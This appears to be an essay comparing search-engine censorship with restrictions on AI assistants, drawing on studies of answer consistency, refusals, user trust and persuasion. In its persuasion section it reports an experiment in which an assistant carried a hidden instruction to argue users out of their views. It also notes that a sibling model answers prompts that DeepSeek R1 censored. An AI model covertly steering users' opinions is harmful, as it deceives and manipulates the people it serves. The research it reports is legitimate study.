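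## Where does the comparison between search engines and AI assistants hold, and where does it fail?

Governments make much the same demands of AI developers as they did of search companies, and developers can likewise comply, refuse and risk a block, or stay out of the country. The history of search censorship is a good guide to bargaining between governments and developers, because a state that can block a service has power over it regardless of what the service displays. It is a poorer guide to what users experience, because an assistant gives a single answer, and the wording varies from one person to the next.

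| Point of comparison | Search engine | AI assistant | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state can offer or withhold | Access to its market | Access to its market, and sometimes capital and computing sites | Yes |
| What a restriction removes | Pages, or all results for a query | A fact, a whole answer, or a way of describing something | Partly |
| The same request made twice | Nearly the same list | Different wording, sometimes different facts | No |
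| Keeping a restriction in one country | Easy if the engine applies it last | Easy for an added filter, hard for anything learned in training | Partly |
| Record of what is missing | A blocklist | A list only if a filter or written rule does the removing | Partly |
| Ways around it | Another engine or a VPN | Another assistant, a VPN or a downloaded model | Mostly |

### Auditing an answer that changes

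In 2002 Zittrain and Edelman could show that a site was missing from google.de by finding it on google.com. Each missing site had an address, so anyone could repeat the search and confirm the gap. A fact missing from an assistant's answer is weaker evidence of censorship, since the assistant might have included it if asked again.

Suppose an assistant leaves a certain court ruling out of 10 percent of its answers in one country and 30 percent in another. A tester who asks once in each country finds the ruling present in the first and absent in the second with a probability of only

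0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

In another 7 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.7), the tester sees the reverse and blames the wrong country. The rest of the time the two answers agree. With 100 answers from each country, the margin of error on the 20-point gap would be about 11 points, small enough to establish that the countries differ. A screenshot of one answer therefore proves little about an assistant, although a screenshot of one empty page was good evidence against Bing in 2021.

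Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) show in *ConsistencyAI* how to separate real differences from chance. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, 100 times per topic, and described a different fictional American as the user each time. They then repeated the test with the same fictional person all 100 times, to measure how much each model's answers vary by chance. On a similarity scale where 1 means two answers have the same meaning, the models averaged 0.86 across different users and ranged from 0.67 to 0.91. An auditor could use the same design with countries in place of people.

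The user's politics complicate such a comparison. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up new ChatGPT accounts and gave them typical Republican or Democratic opinions, partly through ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. The "Republican" accounts got answers that mentioned the economy and local matters more often, and the "Democratic" accounts got more about democracy and global matters. The study was small, but *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found a similar effect with many more answers. On Catalan independence, answers from OpenAI's GPT moved toward the user's side by 1.2 points for each step in the user's stated identity, and DeepSeek's by 2.3, on a scale with its midpoint at 5. On climate change, GPT's answers hardly moved. An auditor who compared answers in Madrid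 and Barcelona might therefore find a difference caused by the users' opinions rather than by Spanish law.

Refusals are ambiguous too. On abortion, GPT declined to take a position in 7 percent of answers, Anthropic's Claude in 92 percent and Google's Gemma in all of them, and no government is known to have asked for these refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) notes that researchers lack a systematic way to tell a safety refusal from political censorship. It proposes removing the political content from a request and asking again. If the model then complies, politics probably triggered the refusal. This is a sensible test, but a developer may also have its own reasons for training a model to avoid politics.

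### What a notice can tell the user

The notice OpenAI has promised can work when a filter or a written rule removes something, but not when the model has learned in training to avoid a subject. A developer could test for such gaps and publish the subjects and languages in which the model's answers are unreliable, but few users would check that list before asking a question.

Companies may also lose users' trust by being candid. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine search questions, such as whether gun control affects crime. People trusted an answer less when colours marked how confident the AI was in each passage, even if some of the marks indicated high confidence. Reference links raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as real ones. A notice that an answer omits material for legal reasons might also lower trust,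 though the experiment did not include one. The finding on links is more worrying, because a filtered assistant could cite only state-approved newspapers, with working links, and users would probably trust it more because of the links.

People also overlook labels. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 387 of about 2,000 participants could not say correctly whether the results page they had seen contained an AI summary. The label was in small type, as such labels often are.

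### Do people check what a chatbot tells them?

Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on a survey in dozens of countries, reports that 10 percent of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Only 1 percent call it their main source. Twenty percent of people trust news from chatbots, while 37 percent trust most news most of the time. That trust in chatbots is higher among people who use them, at 44 percent, than among non-users, at 17 percent.

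Across 27 countries, 4 percent of everyone surveyed said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 percent from a search engine. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9 percent of those surveyed used chatbots for news. A little under half of those users say they regularly click through, and they were more likely than search users to say they clicked to verify something. People tend to overstate good habits, so the true share who click through is probably lower. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that a third of people in six countries consistently click through from the AI answers that now appear above ordinary search results, while 28 percent rarely or never do.

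Li and Aral compared people's trust in the same information when it was presented as an AI answer or as ordinary search results. People trusted the AI version slightly less, but this difference did not hold in one of the study's statistical checks. Participants with more trust in the AI answers clicked on them more and spent less time reading them.

A third of people who use chatbots for news have asked one whether a source is reliable. This use ranks especially high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low. People there may be using the chatbot to check newspapers they distrust, a role search engines never had so explicitly. If the chatbot follows the same speech rules as the newspapers, the check is worthless, and the user has no obvious way to know.

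### How far a slanted assistant moves opinions

Qiu and colleagues documented what DeepSeek leaves out of its answers, but left open how much such answers persuade people. Many experiments have found that a chatbot can change people's minds when researchers pay them to debate it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant that 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used for four weeks to get used to it, then for another eight. During those eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The other groups had an unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive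 conversation about basic income at the end.

The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The assistant had few chances to persuade, because the subject came up in only 3.4 percent of conversations and 40 percent of the group never encountered it. But even those who encountered the argument moved very little.

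This is reassuring about a company that wants to promote one policy secretly. A national restriction works differently, because a government that wants to hide a massacre only needs the assistant to give a slanted answer when somebody asks about it. In a test closer to that situation, from the same project, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that gave either a balanced view or a favourable one. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. But this test measured attitudes to something everyone knows about. A person who has never heard of an event has no opinion to defend and no memory to compare with the answer, so the effect on knowledge could be much larger. However, few people ask such questions. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that about 6 percent of American conversations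 with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

Users partly noticed the hidden persuasion. They were somewhat more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to go on using it or to recommend it. But they trusted it as much as the other groups did, and sent about as many messages (for which they were being paid). Velez and colleagues suggest that outside audits could catch this kind of manipulation, because it has to appear in the answers. It would take some patience. At a rate of 3.4 percent, an auditor who did not know the subject would need 20 ordinary conversations for an even chance of seeing one instance:

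1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50

An omission is harder still, since it never appears in the answer at all.

Warnings can weaken persuasion, depending on their content. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans who held a common misconception about economics discussed it with ChatGPT. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning cut persuasion by 28 percent and slightly lowered trust in chatbots generally. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports that a short general warning also weakens persuasion. However, ChatGPT had been told to stay truthful in the first experiment, so the warning protected mistaken beliefs from correct arguments. A blunt notice that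 an assistant is politically biased could likewise make people doubt its sound answers along with the slanted ones.

A label giving the assistant's nationality seems to have much less effect. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were the same OpenAI model. Before the debate, participants thought the "Chinese" chatbot was less well-meaning but no less competent, and it persuaded them just as well. The subjects were government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid, so the label gave participants little reason for suspicion. They might have been warier of a Chinese chatbot if the debate had been about Taiwan.

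### How users react when an assistant declines

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people to each judge 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health and law. The replies included true answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. People liked true answers best, but they preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false ones as less accurate. Giving a short reason, such as conflicting information, made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. People rated the answers of an assistant that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that never did.

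If this also holds for politics, a developer has a commercial reason to replace refusals with the official account, a change that Yang and colleagues found in successive versions of Qwen. But Nahar and colleagues left out political questions, and the refusals they studied either cited a lack of knowledge or gave no reason. Someone who learns that a law forbids an answer might be angrier, or might respect the assistant more for its honesty.

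*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that participants reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial answers. This supports the reading of OpenAI's policy in which ChatGPT answers what it can and indicates what it has left out. But the study also found that the way a chatbot responded accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in participants' views on how a chatbot ought to respond, while the intentions of the person asking accounted for almost none. People seem to base their idea of how a chatbot should behave on how they see it behave, so they might come to regard a restriction as normal, as the Chinese internet users surveyed by Wang and Mark said they had.

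Trust in a restricted assistant may depend on what people think of the state behind it. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports an early 2025 survey of 405 people in mainland China who had used both domestic and foreign assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated DeepSeek's competence at 3.58 and ChatGPT's at 3.50. For emotional trust, such as willingness to share feelings with the assistant, DeepSeek scored 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18. Among respondents with little trust in the government's handling of AI, the competence gap disappeared and the emotional trust gap shrank to 0.09.

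Huang and colleagues suggest that people who trust the government see DeepSeek's limits as protection. They may be right, but the published questions did not cover censorship, so some respondents may never have encountered it. The participants were mostly young, and all of them had found a way to use a foreign assistant, so they do not represent the Chinese public well. One would expect such people to be unusually sceptical of domestic products, yet they still preferred DeepSeek on average.

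### The case for local models

A single global assistant is not a neutral alternative to regional ones. It already favours American answers to everyday questions, as Mor-Lan and colleagues found. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that language models also lean left politically, the larger ones more so, and that the lean varies with the language of the question. The developer's country made no significant difference. *AuAu* (2026), a test of how often models endorse authoritarian ideas, likewise found that models from authoritarian countries did so no more often than others, though it used only English, in which Chinese models usually show less of their government's influence. Still, both studies suggest that a developer's nationality predicts a model's answers on subjects sensitive to that country's government much better than it predicts the model's general outlook.

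For speakers of smaller languages, the problem is more basic. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes a test in which ChatGPT correctly translated 28 of 30 sentences from Indonesian into English, 19 from English into Indonesian, and none from English into Sundanese, a major language of Java. Researchers have responded by building their own models, including 35 in Southeast Asia between 2020 and 2024. The region's languages made up 13 percent of the original training text for Singapore's SEA-LION, compared with less than half a percent for Meta's Llama 2. In India, a quarter of the training text for BharatGen's model is in Indian languages, according to *Aligning AI with Culture* in Communications of the ACM.

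Builders of country-specific assistants want more than good translation. Elina Noor, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in the Taipei Times that Balinese chronicles don't follow Western ideas of chronological order, so a model trained on Western scholarship may treat them as mere legend. Colonial officials in Indonesia read their own assumptions into Javanese chronicles, and historians later accepted the results as fact. A model trained on those texts would repeat the error even if it wrote fluent Javanese. Fabro Steibel of Brazil's Institute for Technology and Society makes a similar point in Communications of the ACM about Senegal, where users may learn their own country's history in French and from a colonial perspective. A model that corrects this gives people access to more knowledge without taking any away from people elsewhere.

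But independence is hard to achieve because training a model from scratch is expensive, so most developers in the region adapt a foreign one. Five of the 21 regional models released in 2024 used Alibaba's Qwen, and Noor warns that a Western slant in these models may have been replaced by views filtered to suit the Chinese government.

A government's preferred answers are not necessarily its people's values. Indonesia has more than 700 languages, and the Carnegie Endowment points out that rulers in the region have used language policy both to unite their countries and to divide them. A model meant to represent Indonesia can leave out most Indonesians. People within a country also disagree about censorship itself, as Wang and Mark's survey showed even in China, where opposition carries some risk. A ministry that makes an assistant defend the official view is therefore taking one side of a domestic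 argument.

It matters who makes the decisions. Masakhane, an African research group with over 1,000 participants in 30 countries, lets local communities manage its language projects. BharatGen is a government initiative, though university researchers built its model. Communications of the ACM notes that people already argue about who should govern such models and what the models should leave out. Outsiders have more reason to test a state-funded model when the state also decides what counts as correct, though state funding alone doesn't prove political control.

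### Does one assistant make people more alike?

Another argument for local models is that millions of people who write with the same assistant may start to sound and think alike. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) suggests how this could happen. In its main study, 1,501 people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a political proposal. An AI model wrote another from their notes, rating or paragraph, and they edited it until they felt it expressed their view. About 10,000 readers, who did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted, rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities. The AI-assisted paragraphs gave readers systematically different impressions of the writers than the writers' own paragraphs did, although the writers had approved the AI-assisted versions.

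This shows that an assistant can change how an opinion comes across without the writer correcting it, but not quite that people become more alike. If AI help made all writers sound a little more formal to the same degree, for example, the differences between them would remain. To show growing uniformity, a study has to find that those differences shrink.

The Carnegie Endowment cites research suggesting that models internally convert questions in other languages into something like English, work on them in that form, and convert the answer back. If so, one culture's assumptions could plausibly enter answers in dozens of languages. Regional assistants might preserve more variety between countries, but having one official assistant per country could reduce variety within each one.

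### Ways around a restricted assistant

People can compare assistants, and many already use more than one. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of American adults use chatbots, and about a quarter do so daily. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* breaks down the Pew results by assistant, with 44 percent for ChatGPT, 24 for Gemini, 17 for Microsoft's Copilot and 14 for Meta AI. These add up to 99 percent, about twice the share who use chatbots, so the average user has tried about two. Switching is also fairly easy. Velez and colleagues had participants ask their usual assistant to summarize their preferences, and the new assistant then used that summary.

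Switching assistants helps only if the other one has different restrictions, and every assistant with a Chinese licence has to satisfy the same content rules. People also need a reason to compare assistants, and the Beijing students who ignored a free VPN evidently didn't feel they had one.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have no real counterpart in search. Nobody can keep a copy of Google's index at home, but a reasonably powerful computer can run a small language model offline, where no firewall can filter its output. A government can still make the model difficult to download or punish people for having it. The model also lacks information about events after its training, and small models contain less information than large ones.

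Chinese open-weight models may keep their restrictions wherever they are run. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored and tried them on DeepSeek-V3, which had contributed to R1's training. V3 censored about 13 percent of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two models because it used only prompts that R1 censored. But it shows that a user may get an answer by trying another model from the same company.

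Assistants can also search the live web, which reduces how much they depend on their training. This helps only if the search engine they use is uncensored, and Bing's Chinese version is censored. With uncensored search, the benefit could be large, because an assistant can read a foreign newspaper and translate it. In the Reuters Institute survey, 33 percent of people who use chatbots for news gave translation into their own language as a reason.

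### Which predictions carry over from search

The history of search engine censorship supports some predictions about governments, companies and users that do not depend on the form of the answer. Developers who face vague rules and heavy penalties will restrict more than the law requires. If a government drives out an assistant, people who rely on it for work will lose useful knowledge on subjects nobody wanted to censor, as economists and inventors did when Google left China. They will lose less if a good substitute remains. Most users who know that their assistant is restricted will probably keep using it without looking elsewhere. The evidence for this last prediction concerns students and news websites, but there is no obvious reason why people would be more likely to check an assistant's answers.

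Predictions about what users notice and trust need evidence from studies of AI assistants. Search studies can't show whether people detect a missing fact in a fluent paragraph, how much less they rely on an answer that admits to an omission, or how years of slightly slanted answers affect what they know. The persuasion experiments are a start, but they lasted weeks, involved Americans and measured opinions rather than knowledge. Huang and colleagues' survey gives reason to doubt that restrictions reduce trust at all.

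Regional assistants may leave whole populations with different sets of facts, but this is a guess. Users who get a single answer are less likely to come across a page that censors dislike than users who get ten links, which is a reason to expect more division than search produced. But assistants can translate, users can ask them follow-up questions, and hardly anyone depends on one for news yet, which are reasons to expect less. People may also come to distrust assistants everywhere once they learn that some are filtered, though this is also a guess.

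People may have less knowledge in common even where no government interferes. Two people who ran the same Google search in southern China in 2011 saw nearly the same results, so each had a fair idea of what the other could find. Two neighbours who ask an assistant the same question today may get different facts, by chance or because it has inferred something about their politics, so neither can be sure what the other has read. A comparison between countries has to use these differences within a country as its baseline.
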